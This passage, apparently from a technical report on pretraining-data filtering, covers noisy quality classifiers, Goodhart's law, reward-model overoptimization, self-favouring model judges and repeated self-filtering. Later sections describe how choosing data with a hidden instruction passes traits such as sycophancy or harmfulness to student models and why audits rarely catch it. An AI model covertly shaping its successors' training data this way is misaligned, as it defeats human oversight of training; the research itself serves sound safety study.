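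The texts that remain after filtering may also be unrepresentative of those removed. Deas and colleagues found that filtering with C4's word list changed the mix of grammatical features in the corpus's African American English. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but far less common afterwards. Among the remaining texts in which native speakers found features of the dialect, they thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were marketing posts by companies imitating the dialect. Giving the remaining texts more weight would restore the dialect's share of the corpus, but it would also train the model on more caricatures of the dialect.

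Even perfect reweighting only restores the balance of the unfiltered data. OpenAI set out to correct the bias its filters had added, and did not correct the excess of male executives already in that data.

For the next version, OpenAI also changed the filters themselves. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes looser general filters for sex and violence, combined with narrower ones for especially important categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This kept more images of women in the training data and reduced the need to compensate for their removal. In an early trial of DALL·E 3, the people in its pictures were mostly white, young and female.

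## What the highest-scoring documents have in common

Developers often keep only a small part of the web. FineWeb-Edu's labeller kept about 9% of tokens. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) reports that OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 discarded about 98.7% of its data. A page can rank near the top because it is good or because the labeller overrates it. Strict filtering therefore collects overrated pages, even if the labeller's errors are random and favour no dialect or subject.

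A simple model shows how many. Let a document's score be s = v + e, where v is its true value for training and e is the labeller's error. Suppose that v and e are independent and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If developers could rank documents by true value and keep the best share k, the average value of the kept text would be

φ(z)/k

where z is the cut-off in standard deviations and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve there. For the best 10%, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.176, so the average is 1.76.

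The top 10% of documents ranked by true value have an average value of 1.76, but the top 10% ranked by score have an average value of 1.24. The score is the sum of value and error, which each have a variance of 1, so the score has a variance of 2. The top 10% by score therefore have an average score of 1.76 × √2, or 2.48, and value and error each contribute half of it.

| Share kept | Average value | Average error | Average value if ranked by value | Kept documents that belong there |
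|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 10% | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.76 | 47% |
| 1% | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.67 | 27% |

The highest-scoring documents are better than average, but the labeller overrates them by as much as they exceed the average. The last column gives the share of kept documents that ranking by true value would also have kept. At the strictest threshold, that share is only about a quarter.

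If the variances differ, value accounts for a share σ²ᵥ/(σ²ᵥ + σ²ₑ) of a high score. A developer who knew both variances could multiply every score by this share to get each document's expected value. But this wouldn't change the order of the scores, so the filter would keep the same documents.

### Very large errors and Goodhart's law

With bell-curve errors, a stricter threshold still raises the average value, but it may not if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a bell curve. Suppose the labeller adds 10 points to 1% of documents, regardless of their value. These could be pages of exam questions that closely resemble the labeller's examples of good text, whether or not their answers are right. They make up a tenth of the top 10% of documents by score, which still has an average value of 1.15, but almost all of the top 1%, where the average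 is about zero, no better than in the unfiltered corpus.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the errors are independent of value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of documents above the threshold falls back to the corpus average as the threshold rises, because an extremely high score is far more likely to come from a huge error than from high value. If the errors have a light enough tail, as a bell curve does, and value has no upper limit, the average value grows without limit as the threshold rises. Squeezing scores into the range from 0 to 1 doesn't help a filter that keeps a fixed share of documents, because their ranking stays the same.

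Both results assume that errors are independent of value. If they aren't, and both follow bell curves, each extra point of score adds on average

(σ²ᵥ + c)/(σ²ᵥ + σ²ₑ + 2c)

points of value, where c is the covariance between value and error. A labeller that overrates poor text and underrates good text has a negative c. With σ²ᵥ = 1, σ²ₑ = 4 and c = −1.5, the result is −0.25, so higher-scoring documents are worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses such dependent errors, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that very heavy tails can also make a measure negatively correlated with its goal.

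These are cases of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several ways this can happen. Choosing basketball players by height alone is an example of regressional Goodhart, because height is only partly correlated with skill, and the bell-curve calculation describes the same effect. The exam pages are an example of extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection reaches unusual cases where the correlation no longer holds.

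Gao found signs of Goodhart's law in an early test of quality filtering. The test compared 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on text from filters that discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. As the filters became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell. Each model was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, so a shortage of data can't explain the fall.

Gao attributed the fall to regressional Goodhart, but in the bell-curve model that effect only makes the gains smaller. A second experiment suggests a better explanation. The share of text resembling books stayed roughly level until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical research abstracts declined earlier. The labeller's examples of good text were pages that Reddit users had linked to, so strict filtering removed kinds of writing they rarely link to. Scoring documents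 individually also doesn't measure variety. A model learns less from the ten-thousandth page of one kind than from the first, even if both get the same score.

### What the classifier compares

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues at Apple (2026) built a typical labeller of this sort to examine how it works. They represented the text with an embedding model and fitted a logistic regression to distinguish between equal numbers of documents from a small reference set and from the web. They then scored each web document by how likely it was to come from the reference set, and kept the highest-scoring fraction k. Their reference sets included OpenOrca, a collection of machine-written answers to instructions, and KnowledgePile, a collection of web text chosen for its knowledge.

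Models with 350 million parameters generally answered more of ARC-Easy's science questions correctly when their training data was filtered more strictly. As filtering became stricter, the models at first got better at predicting the reference set, but then got worse. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile as the reference, the most strictly filtered models predicted it less well than a model trained on unfiltered web text. This suggests that stricter filtering didn't improve accuracy by finding text more like the reference set.

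The explanation lies in the score. An ideal classifier trained this way ranks text by the ratio

r(x) = p_ref(x)/p_web(x)

where the two probabilities say how common text x is in the reference set and on the web. Text ranks highly if it is much more common in the reference set than on the web. Text that is common in both doesn't.

Suppose a reference set is 60% clear explanations and 40% ordinary prose, while the web is 2% clear explanations, 40% ordinary prose and 58% junk. Dividing each type's share of the reference set by its share of the web gives ratios of 30, 1 and 0. Keeping the top 42% of the web removes the junk, which helps the model predict everything in the reference set. Keeping the top 2% leaves only explanations, so the model never sees the ordinary prose that makes up 40% of the reference set. Scores on a benchmark of clear explanations would improve in both cases.

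Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing KnowledgePile into ten parts by score. As filtering became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring part and much worse at predicting the lowest. In effect, the filter had selected the highest-scoring part of its own reference set, which happened to be the part closest to the ARC-Easy benchmark in the embedding space.

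They also report that filtered web text can be better for training than the reference text itself, even when reference text is plentiful, but the reference set in that test was already filtered web text. OpenOrca was too small for this test, so they used it to select the top 20% of the web and used that as the reference set. They then trained a second classifier on this set and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the 20%. This shows that a second, stricter round of filtering helped, but not that filtered web text is better than the original OpenOrca.

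Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering works mainly by removing bad text and that developers shouldn't expect it to find a small set of excellent text. Their strongest evidence is that a model trained on a middling band of scores predicted text from the top 5% better than a model trained on the top 5% itself. The middling bands probably contain more variety. But removing bad text can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on ARC-Easy often kept rising at thresholds that discarded much more than the bad text. Very strict filtering seems to help with a particular kind of question more than with language in general.

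The 2026 version of the study is more favourable to filtering than the first version, *The Data-Quality Illusion* (2025). It keeps the finding about the reference set but adds the claim that filtered text can be better than reference text. It also proposes another definition of quality, under which dataset A is cleaner than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B better than a model trained on B does. The classifier's scores don't consistently meet this definition. The lay summary published with *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* at ICML is closer to the first version, and warns that filters may not measure quality as directly as people assume.

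The researchers also found that their labeller wrongly gave short pages higher scores, because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than most web pages. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca examples didn't fix this, but shortening the web examples to match did. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses length to illustrate causal Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be long, a scorer may learn to reward length, but selecting for length won't make the answers more informative.

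### Combining labellers

Averaging several labellers' scores reduces the part of the error that differs between them. The table extends the bell-curve model to this case, with each labeller as accurate as before.

| Ranking | Average value, top 10% | Average value, top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller | 1.24 | 1.88 |
| Three, independent errors | 1.52 | 2.31 |
| Three, half the error variance shared | 1.36 | 2.06 |
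| Unlimited number, half the error variance shared | 1.43 | 2.18 |
| True value | 1.76 | 2.67 |

Averaging the scores of three labellers with independent errors works better than averaging any number of labellers that share half their error variance. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that changing the random sample used to train a labeller affected benchmark results more than changing the language model's random seed. Averaging several copies trained on different samples should reduce this effect, but not errors from a mistake in the scoring instructions, which all the copies would share.

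*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) combined three classifiers. Two were trained with FineWeb-Edu's method on the same sample pages, but a different model scored the pages for each. The third came from DCLM, another open dataset, and was trained on instruction data and popular explanatory posts from Reddit. Each classifier sorted the corpus into 20 equal bands, and each document received the highest of its three bands.

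If three labellers' errors were independent and normally distributed, the top 10% of documents ranked by their highest score would have an average value of about 1.4, between the results for one labeller and for the average of three. A huge error by any one labeller would still put a document at the top. Using the median score would prevent that, but would reject good pages that only one labeller recognises.

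Su and colleagues chose the highest score because they wanted more text. In one web snapshot, they found that only 10% of the documents rated as high quality by either FineWeb-Edu's or DCLM's labeller were rated that way by both. The labellers may be finding different kinds of good text or making different mistakes, and the overlap alone can't show which.

The training results favour the first explanation. Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, changing only the labeller that selected the high-quality web text. The combined labeller rated 25% of the tokens as high quality, compared with 8% to 14% for the individual labellers. The model trained with the combined labeller averaged 59.4% on ten tasks, slightly above the 59.0% for FineWeb-Edu's labeller and 58.4% for DCLM's. The main gain from combining labellers was therefore two to three times as much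 text of about the same usefulness. The high-quality part of the finished dataset led to a score of 59.0% on MMLU, against 53.4% for DCLM, but the dataset also included machine-written questions and answers, so the difference can't all be attributed to the labellers.

### Milder thresholds

A lower threshold keeps more of the good text that a labeller underrates. It also makes badly overrated documents a smaller share of the text kept, as in the example where they filled the top 1% but only a tenth of the top 10%. It doesn't correct the ranking, so a kind of text that always scores near the bottom will still disappear unless the developer stops filtering.

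Mohri compared an unfiltered web sample of 670 million tokens with five filtered versions. Small models did better with filtered text. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave the lowest prediction error on three reference datasets. Even adding twice as many pages of shuffled words helped a model of that size after enough training. A large model can apparently learn from such pages which words appear together without learning to write in shuffled order.

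Mohri projects that an unfiltered 240-trillion-token corpus would overtake a moderately filtered one at about 10³⁰ calculations. That is about 2,000 times the computation used in the largest training run Mohri cites, so for now most developers have reason to filter. The result doesn't extend to false text. Mohri expects a model of any size to learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it reads this often enough.

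Some evidence also supports strict thresholds. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, 2025) reports that repeating a strictly filtered dataset up to ten times can give better results than training once on a dataset ten times as large. The best threshold can change during training. In an experiment with 100-million-parameter models, *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that documents between the 95th and 99th percentiles worked best at first, but after about 5 billion tokens a range starting at the 90th worked better.

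Developers can avoid a single cut-off by repeating good documents more often than mediocre ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this consistently did better than ordinary filtering in tests of 1-billion-parameter models. Reflection adopted the method with twenty quality bands, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. As with Marin's bands, a small error near a band's edge matters less than it would with a single cut-off. But overrated documents collect in the top band, which is repeated the most.

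### Separate criteria and small training runs

Scoring documents on several criteria can reduce errors that affect only one of them. A page that looks educational because it is full of technical terms may still score poorly for readability. *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 scores, including simple text statistics, similarity to books and Wikipedia, and ratings by trained classifiers.

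To decide how much each score should count, they trained small models on text selected with random sets of weights, then used a regression to predict which other weights would work best, much as Marin did for its mixture of topics and quality bands. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens of the selected text averaged 47.0% on their benchmarks, compared with 43.8% for random text and 46.2% for text selected by the best single criterion, an educational-value score.

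Any good criterion therefore gives most of the improvement over random text. Although the combination had a better average, it did worse than the educational score alone on commonsense reasoning (45.4% against 46.7%). Four of the scores came from classifiers trained on the same Llama model's ratings, so they may share its errors.

Small training runs can reveal some errors that all the labellers share, because the runs measure how text affects a model's performance. Su and colleagues tested each of their 20 bands by adding it to the training data of a partly trained model, then regrouped the bands by the results. This test can show that a whole band was rated too high, but it can't separate overrated from underrated documents within a band. It also misses errors that don't affect the benchmarks. For example, a filter could remove most of the writing in a dialect without lowering a science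 score.

The fitted mixture is also chosen using noisy scores. A developer who picks the best of thousands of predicted mixtures will tend to pick one whose predicted score is too high, just as a filter picks overrated documents. Zhuang and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging several of the best predicted sets of weights, but averaging can't help if the benchmark is a poor goal. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents directly by their expected contribution to benchmarks, which removes the need for a reference set but makes the choice of benchmarks more important.

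### From quality scores to preference scores

The selection arithmetic applies to any noisy score, including estimates of what people would want a model to write. The experimental findings are less certain to apply to those estimates, because good training text isn't always text that people want a model to produce. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), filtering for quality made a model generate more toxic text, and filtering out toxic text made it generate less.

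How strictly developers select text also matters. Researchers often measure this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the distribution of selected text has moved from that of the full corpus. For a filter that keeps a share k, it is ln(1/k), or 2.3 for the top 10% and 4.6 for the top 1%. The labeller in the earlier example with four kinds of text accepted 87% of the corpus, which gives only 0.14. Tagging most text "good" therefore selects much less strongly for a high preference score than strict quality filtering does for a high quality score, though bad text that the labeller fails to recognize is still tagged "good".

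Optimising too strongly for a preference score can make results worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used one reward model to stand in for people and trained others to imitate it. As a language model was optimised to score well with an imitation, its score from the original reward model first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the rise as proportional to the square root of the language model's divergence from its starting point. The bell-curve model predicts roughly the same rise under strict selection but no fall, so the imitations' errors must have been larger at the extremes or less independent of value than the bell-curve model assumes.

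Kwa and colleagues looked for very large errors in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts roughly followed a bell curve, and a search for unusually high-scoring text found nothing extreme. This is reassuring about the worst case in their theorem, but they think real errors probably do depend on value. They also didn't test web pages, which often differ greatly from the answers that reward models are trained to score.

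Mohri's finding that large models can tolerate junk is the least likely to carry over to preference tags. Junk does little harm if a model can learn to distinguish it from good text. But a model learns a bad document tagged "good" as good text, so the document resembles the false statement about Copenhagen more than it resembles a page of shuffled words.

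## When the classifier's judgement replaces human judgement

A model that learns from a classifier's labels to treat a bad document as good has inherited one of the classifier's mistakes. The inheritance claim is that, when the classifier and people disagree about a text, the labels generally cause the trained model to judge it as the classifier did.

Testing the claim requires a set D of new texts that the classifier and people label differently. Because there are only two labels, the model must agree with either the classifier or people on each text in D. The model's inheritance rate is the share of D on which it agrees with the classifier. An exact copy of the classifier would score 100%, and a model that shared people's judgement would score 0%.

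A high rate alone wouldn't confirm the claim, because models can disagree with people for other reasons. A model trained on the raw web might accept politely worded abuse because its training data contained so much of it. Researchers would also need the rate for a control model trained on the same text without labels. Better still, they could label one corpus with two labellers that have different known blind spots, and train a model on each version. If each model had only its own labeller's blind spot, the labels would be the cause. If both models agreed with people on D, or made the same mistakes as each other, the claim would be false in that setting.

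Overall agreement with people is a poor substitute for this test. The labeller in the four-kinds example agrees with people on 92% of the corpus. A model that copied the labeller exactly would also agree with people 92% of the time, and one that corrected half of the labeller's errors would agree 96% of the time. A random sample of 500 texts would include only about 40 from D, and the two models would differ only on those.

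### Grading with the original scorer

If a labeller always gives the same text the same label, it will accept everything an ideal model writes under the "good" tag, however inaccurate the labeller is. In the four-kinds example, it would accept all of the output, including the 5.7% that people would object to.

Korbak and colleagues graded their 2023 models with the same scorers they had used to label the training text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues similarly used Perspective to filter the corpus and then to score the models' writing. They warn that "toxic" in their results means text that triggers the classifier, which a person might not call toxic.

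Other graders can disagree with the classifier. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, human ratings differed from Perspective's. Stranisci and colleagues ran their three guardrails on 257,210 sentences that none of four pretraining filters had flagged, and each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe. Many of these sentences involved privacy or copyright, which the filters were never meant to detect. But 2,948 fell under representation and toxicity, which most of the filters are meant to detect.

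However, a second machine grader can't replace human judgement. Two of the guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, but the two students who judged sentences for the same audit would have kept 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged. The students' sample wasn't representative.

The second grader should at least be unrelated to the labeller. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that language models used as judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself, a model it descends from, or another model in the same family. This bias was harder to detect than other known biases of model judges.

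Nobody appears to have published the full test, with human labels on D and a control model. The closest result is that Li, Tang and colleagues' model and its labeller had almost equal recall, but this doesn't show whether they missed the same answers. The rest of the evidence covers separate steps between human judgement and the finished model.

### From people to the next labeller

The chain runs from people to the annotator model, then to the labeller, and then to the trained model. It can continue if the trained model, or one like it, annotates the sample for the next corpus.

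Suppose human judgements pass down a chain from an annotator to a labeller, a trained model and then the next labeller. Each link agrees with the one before it on 90% of documents, and its mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions. Agreement with people then falls from 90% for the annotator to 82% for the labeller, 76% for the trained model and 70% for the next labeller, because the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones is multiplied by 0.8 at each link. Developers who check each link only against the previous one will see 90% agreement every time.

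Checks are even more misleading when the copying is exact. If every later link reproduces the annotator's labels perfectly, each check after the first shows 100% agreement even though all of the annotator's mistakes remain.

Labellers are often checked against another model because human labels are expensive. *propella-1* evaluates its labeller against a commercial language model and finds that it agreed with this reference more often than much larger general-purpose models did. That is weak evidence that people would agree with the labeller's three billion annotations. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used human judgements, and traced much of the trouble with FineWeb-Edu-style labels to the annotator model.

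The choice of annotator can matter as much as the instructions it is given. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compared Qwen and Llama models as judges of instruction data quality on a subset of 30,000 examples. Qwen rated far more of them "excellent", while Llama spread its ratings more evenly. The researchers chose Llama partly for that reason and partly because it worked better with their software. An even spread doesn't prove that the ratings are accurate, though it looks more plausible.

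An earlier labeller's choices can help a later one if they suit the new task, as may have happened in Rathi and Radford's work on filtering medical text. The labeller that selected FineWeb-Edu was trained on a Llama model's scores for educational quality. Rathi and Radford pretrained the network behind their medical labeller on FineWeb-Edu, then used that labeller to filter medicine out of the same corpus. The Llama model's scores therefore influenced the medical labeller's own training data. Rathi and Radford suspect that this helped, because the network learned medical language better from FineWeb-Edu than it would have from ordinary web text.

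### Biases of language models as judges

Most of the known disagreements between annotator models and people follow patterns, so the theory of noisy labels offers less reassurance than it would if they were random. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) recounts early research which found that model judges were influenced by the order of the answers, preferred longer answers and favoured their own. A model that scores web pages one at a time has no order of answers to be influenced by, but it could still favour longer pages or pages that resemble its own writing.

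*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured this self-preference in current models that ranked answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The effect was largest for two GPT models, Terra and Sol, although their answers came only second and fourth overall. Its size also depended on the measure. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, perhaps only because it marks strictly, but ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Claude Opus ranked its own above 99.4%, which was much more justified because the outside judges also ranked Opus first.

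The Opus result shows why researchers have to separate bias from real quality. *Who Judges Matters* reports that studies that do so, by using tasks with checkable answers or adjusting for quality, still find some bias towards the judge's own family. Some of the research it reviews links this bias to predictability, with judges giving higher marks to text they would have been likely to write. If a corpus labeller did the same, its labels would favour the kind of text earlier labellers had let through, because the text a model finds predictable resembles the text it trained on.

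Machine-written pages might benefit most when a classifier's judgement replaces human judgement. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that language models acting as peer reviewers scored machine-written research papers above human-written ones. The researchers picked the 15 pairs with the largest gaps, which averaged about 0.8 points, for people to re-read. A web classifier trained on such judgements could gradually replace human prose with machine prose, though scoring a research paper is a different task from scoring a web page.

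Reward models, which supply preference labels, have a related problem even though they learn from human choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered answers to add one surface feature at a time, then compared how strongly each feature predicted the choices of people and of reward models. The models relied on the features more than people did. A weak tendency in the human data became a strong one in the models, so the disagreement with people arose in training.

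### Traits that pass through selection

A careful reader could notice the biases above in individual labels. Researchers have separately studied whether a model can pass on a trait through data that shows no sign of it.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) named this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After a "student" copy of the same original model trained on the numbers, it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another test, the teacher had learned to write insecure code, which makes models behave badly in general. Students trained on its numbers gave harmful or antisocial answers about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

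Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same parameters, and the teacher's special training changes them by a small amount Δ_T. The student then learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on unrelated data. If J is the matrix that says how those outputs respond to each parameter, one small step of training with squared error changes the student by

Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

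where η is the step size. The inner product of the two changes is η‖JΔ_T‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher in general, and not only on the data it sees. The argument needs a shared starting point, and in Cloud and colleagues' experiments the effect appeared only between models with the same or closely matching origins.

A labeller writes nothing, so the more relevant question is whether choosing among existing texts can have the same effect. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that it can if someone chooses with a trait in mind. They started with ordinary preference data, in which each prompt p has a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. They gave a model an instruction s, such as to reply in Spanish, and measured how much it raised the probability of each answer:

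Δ(p, r) = log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p)

They then kept the pairs with the highest Δ(p, r⁺) − Δ(p, r⁻). None of the data was in Spanish, but a student trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish. The method also worked when the student came from a different model family.

The proposed explanation is that log P(r | s, p) is approximately an inner product of two vectors, one for the prompt p and answer r and the other for the instruction s. Almost every example then has a tiny positive or negative correlation with the trait. These correlations mostly cancel in a random sample but add up in a selected one.

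*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used this method with a one-billion-parameter model to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, or 3.4%. If the correlations follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the selected pairs average 2.2 and add up to about 55,000. The total for a random 25,000 would typically be about 158 above or below zero. The selected data made several student models more sycophantic or more harmful, depending on the instruction. Lecture notes from MIT describe such effects as amplifying tendencies already present in a model, which fits this explanation.

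These results mainly concern sabotage, because no ordinary labeller compares its scores with and without a hidden instruction. The same limit applies to *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026). In that study, a student model wrote number sequences, and a judge that "loved" an animal picked the best and worst of every five. Training on these choices shifted the student's preference towards the judge's animal, and reversing the choices shifted it away. But here too, each sequence was scored by the difference between the biased judge and a neutral one, which removes everything the two judges have in common.

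Two studies from October 2026 dropped the subtraction. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a student model wrote invented syllables or numbers, and the judge's full score served as the reward. The judge's animal preference made up 0.4% to 4% of its total influence on the scores, but still reached the student in 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, trait and text. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%. Judges that favoured rude or harsh answers could also pass on those traits. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families.

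Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision–Language Models*, tested something closer to routine curation. They made eight versions of each of 8,000 captioned photographs, varying the cropping, colour and compression slightly. For each photograph, curator models trained to prefer owls chose the version that made the human caption most probable. Nobody mentioned owls to the curators at this stage, and the researchers had screened the photographs for owls. Fresh copies of the same original model then trained on the chosen images.

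When Qwen3-VL, one of the four models tested, was trained on the owl curators' choices, 39.1% of its answers were owls, compared with 28.6% when it was trained on neutral curators' choices. In the other three models, the share rose by 1.3 percentage points or less, though more sensitive measurements of probability also moved towards owls. Students trained on the owl curators' choices scored higher than students trained on randomly altered choices in 235 of 240 comparisons. In two models, the students passed the preference on to a second generation through captions they wrote. But the rule for deciding whether an effect was real had no known error rate, and Qwen2.5-VL no longer met it on a new set of photographs.

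### How far this applies to pretraining

All of these language-model experiments fine-tuned existing models, and most used a teacher or judge with the same origins as the student. Pretraining starts from random parameters, and the labeller is usually a small model of a different design, so the transfer should be much weaker.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a teacher model's bias can pass to a student that doesn't share its origin, but the effect is much weaker. They counted how often a student trained on a biased teacher's numbers named the target animal with higher probability than every control student. When the teacher and student were identical 160-million-parameter models, this happened in 97% of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters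 and had read their data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. When they had different architectures, it happened in 14%.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that subliminal learning comes entirely from low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small matrices added to a frozen model. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model instead, so low-rank adaptation can't be the full explanation. It may still account for much of the effect in larger models.

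The annotator could also pass hidden traits to the labeller. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model passed part of its visual preference, through numerical labels for an unrelated task, to a student that started from the same model. FineWeb-Edu's labeller also learned from numerical labels, but it was a very different model from its annotator. For corpora made this way, there is much stronger evidence for concern about open disagreement over what counts as good text than about hidden preferences.

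### Filtering again with the filtered model

One proposal is for developers to run the chain on purpose. They would filter a corpus, train a model on what remains, use that model to filter the corpus further, and repeat. Each model would be cleaner than the last and would leave a cleaner corpus for the next. No published pretraining run appears to have tried this, but the argument for it can be checked by reasoning alone.

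Let Cₙ be the corpus after n rounds and Mₙ the model trained on it. The next corpus, Cₙ₊₁, contains the documents in Cₙ that Mₙ accepts. Each round can only remove documents, so a finite corpus must eventually stop shrinking. At that point the model accepts everything in its own training data, and the corpus is self-consistent.

This convergence follows from counting alone, so it is not evidence that people would approve of the result. The unfiltered web is self-consistent for a model that accepts everything, and so is a corpus from which a prejudiced model has removed every page it rejects. After people choose the starting point, the models' judgements determine the final corpus.

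The case for repetition also assumes that each round removes the same share p of the remaining harmful text, which would leave (1 − p)ⁿ after n rounds. This requires the classifier's mistakes in each round to be independent of its earlier ones. Suppose instead that the classifier misses the same 5% of the harmful text every round and removes 80% of whatever other harmful text remains. The first round would remove 76% of the total, so a developer who measured it would expect each later round to leave 24% of what remained. The last column assumes that each round also removes a random 1% of the acceptable text.

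| Rounds | Harmful text left, by the formula | Harmful text left, with the blind spot | Acceptable text lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 1% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 8.8% | 2% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 5.8% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.00006% | 5.0% | 9.6% |

After three rounds, the blind spot accounts for 87% of the harmful text that remains. Further rounds remove acceptable text and almost no harmful text. If the classifier made fresh mistakes each round, it would no longer have a fixed blind spot, but false alarms would accumulate. At the acceptance rates from the four-kinds example, three such rounds would cut dialect from 5% of the corpus to 1.3%, while polite bad text would fall only to 4.4%.

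Repeated filtering also removes useful text, because some documents are both useful and harmful. If the filter picks harmful documents at random, the share of useful text lost is, on average, the share of harmful text removed multiplied by the share of useful text that is harmful. Suppose there are 10 harmful documents and 100 useful ones, with five that are both. Removing half of the harmful documents at random loses an average of 50% × 5% = 2.5% of the useful text, but removing the five that are also useful loses 5%. A real filter may recognise a clear, well-organised explanation more easily than a muddled one, and would then remove the most useful harmful documents first.

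### Reading the corpus as a form of oversight

The best argument for the proposal is that people can read a corpus but not a model's parameters. Even a single round produces a judgement on every document, which people can compare with their own. They can then spot bad judgements before anyone spends money on training the next model.

Auditors would face the sampling problem described earlier, and they would also need to see the rejected text. If a classifier removes almost all dialect from a corpus, no remaining page will look wrong, so auditors can detect the loss only by comparing the filtered corpus with the original.

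Selection effects are even harder to audit, because the choice of documents can do harm even when each document is harmless. Kim and colleagues tried to predict from an image's settings or content which curator had chosen it. They were right at most 59.7% of the time, and in two of the four models they did no better than guessing. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) cites earlier work in which no tested defence reliably detected such a bias in a dataset or removed it, even when the defenders knew what to look for.

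Statistical comparison is more promising than reading. Jürß and Liò turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the numbers for a clean reference text, and looked for the topic closest to the difference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.83 at naming the hidden topic when they knew which model had made the data and 0.46 when they didn't. Tang and colleagues found that random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as a biased teacher's numbers retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in their smaller models. Comparing frequencies with those of an unbiased source should reveal a signal that simple. Developers who select from a known corpus have such a source in the original corpus, which they can compare with what they kept.

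### Recognising text a model has never read

Repeated filtering may also make each new model worse at recognising harmful text, because each is trained on less of it than the last.

Longpre and colleagues found this effect for toxicity in 2023. They filtered a web corpus at several thresholds, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the results, and fine-tuned each one to identify offensive language in three datasets. The more toxic text they had removed, the worse the models did. The best models on every dataset came from an inverse filter, which removed the text rated least toxic. A shortage of data doesn't explain the pattern, because a strict quality filter removed more than half of the text and the models trained on the rest still improved at the task.

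In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up as much as 25% of the total. The models became steadily better at detecting toxic text as this share rose. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity also became more accurate, by about one percentage point on average. The models with the most 4chan text trained on 28% more text in total, which could account for some of the improvement.

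The researchers explain the result by how networks store concepts. A network with more concepts than dimensions has to represent several of them along overlapping directions. In a toy network, a rare pattern overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples of that pattern. A model trained on little abusive text may therefore confuse abuse with other concepts.

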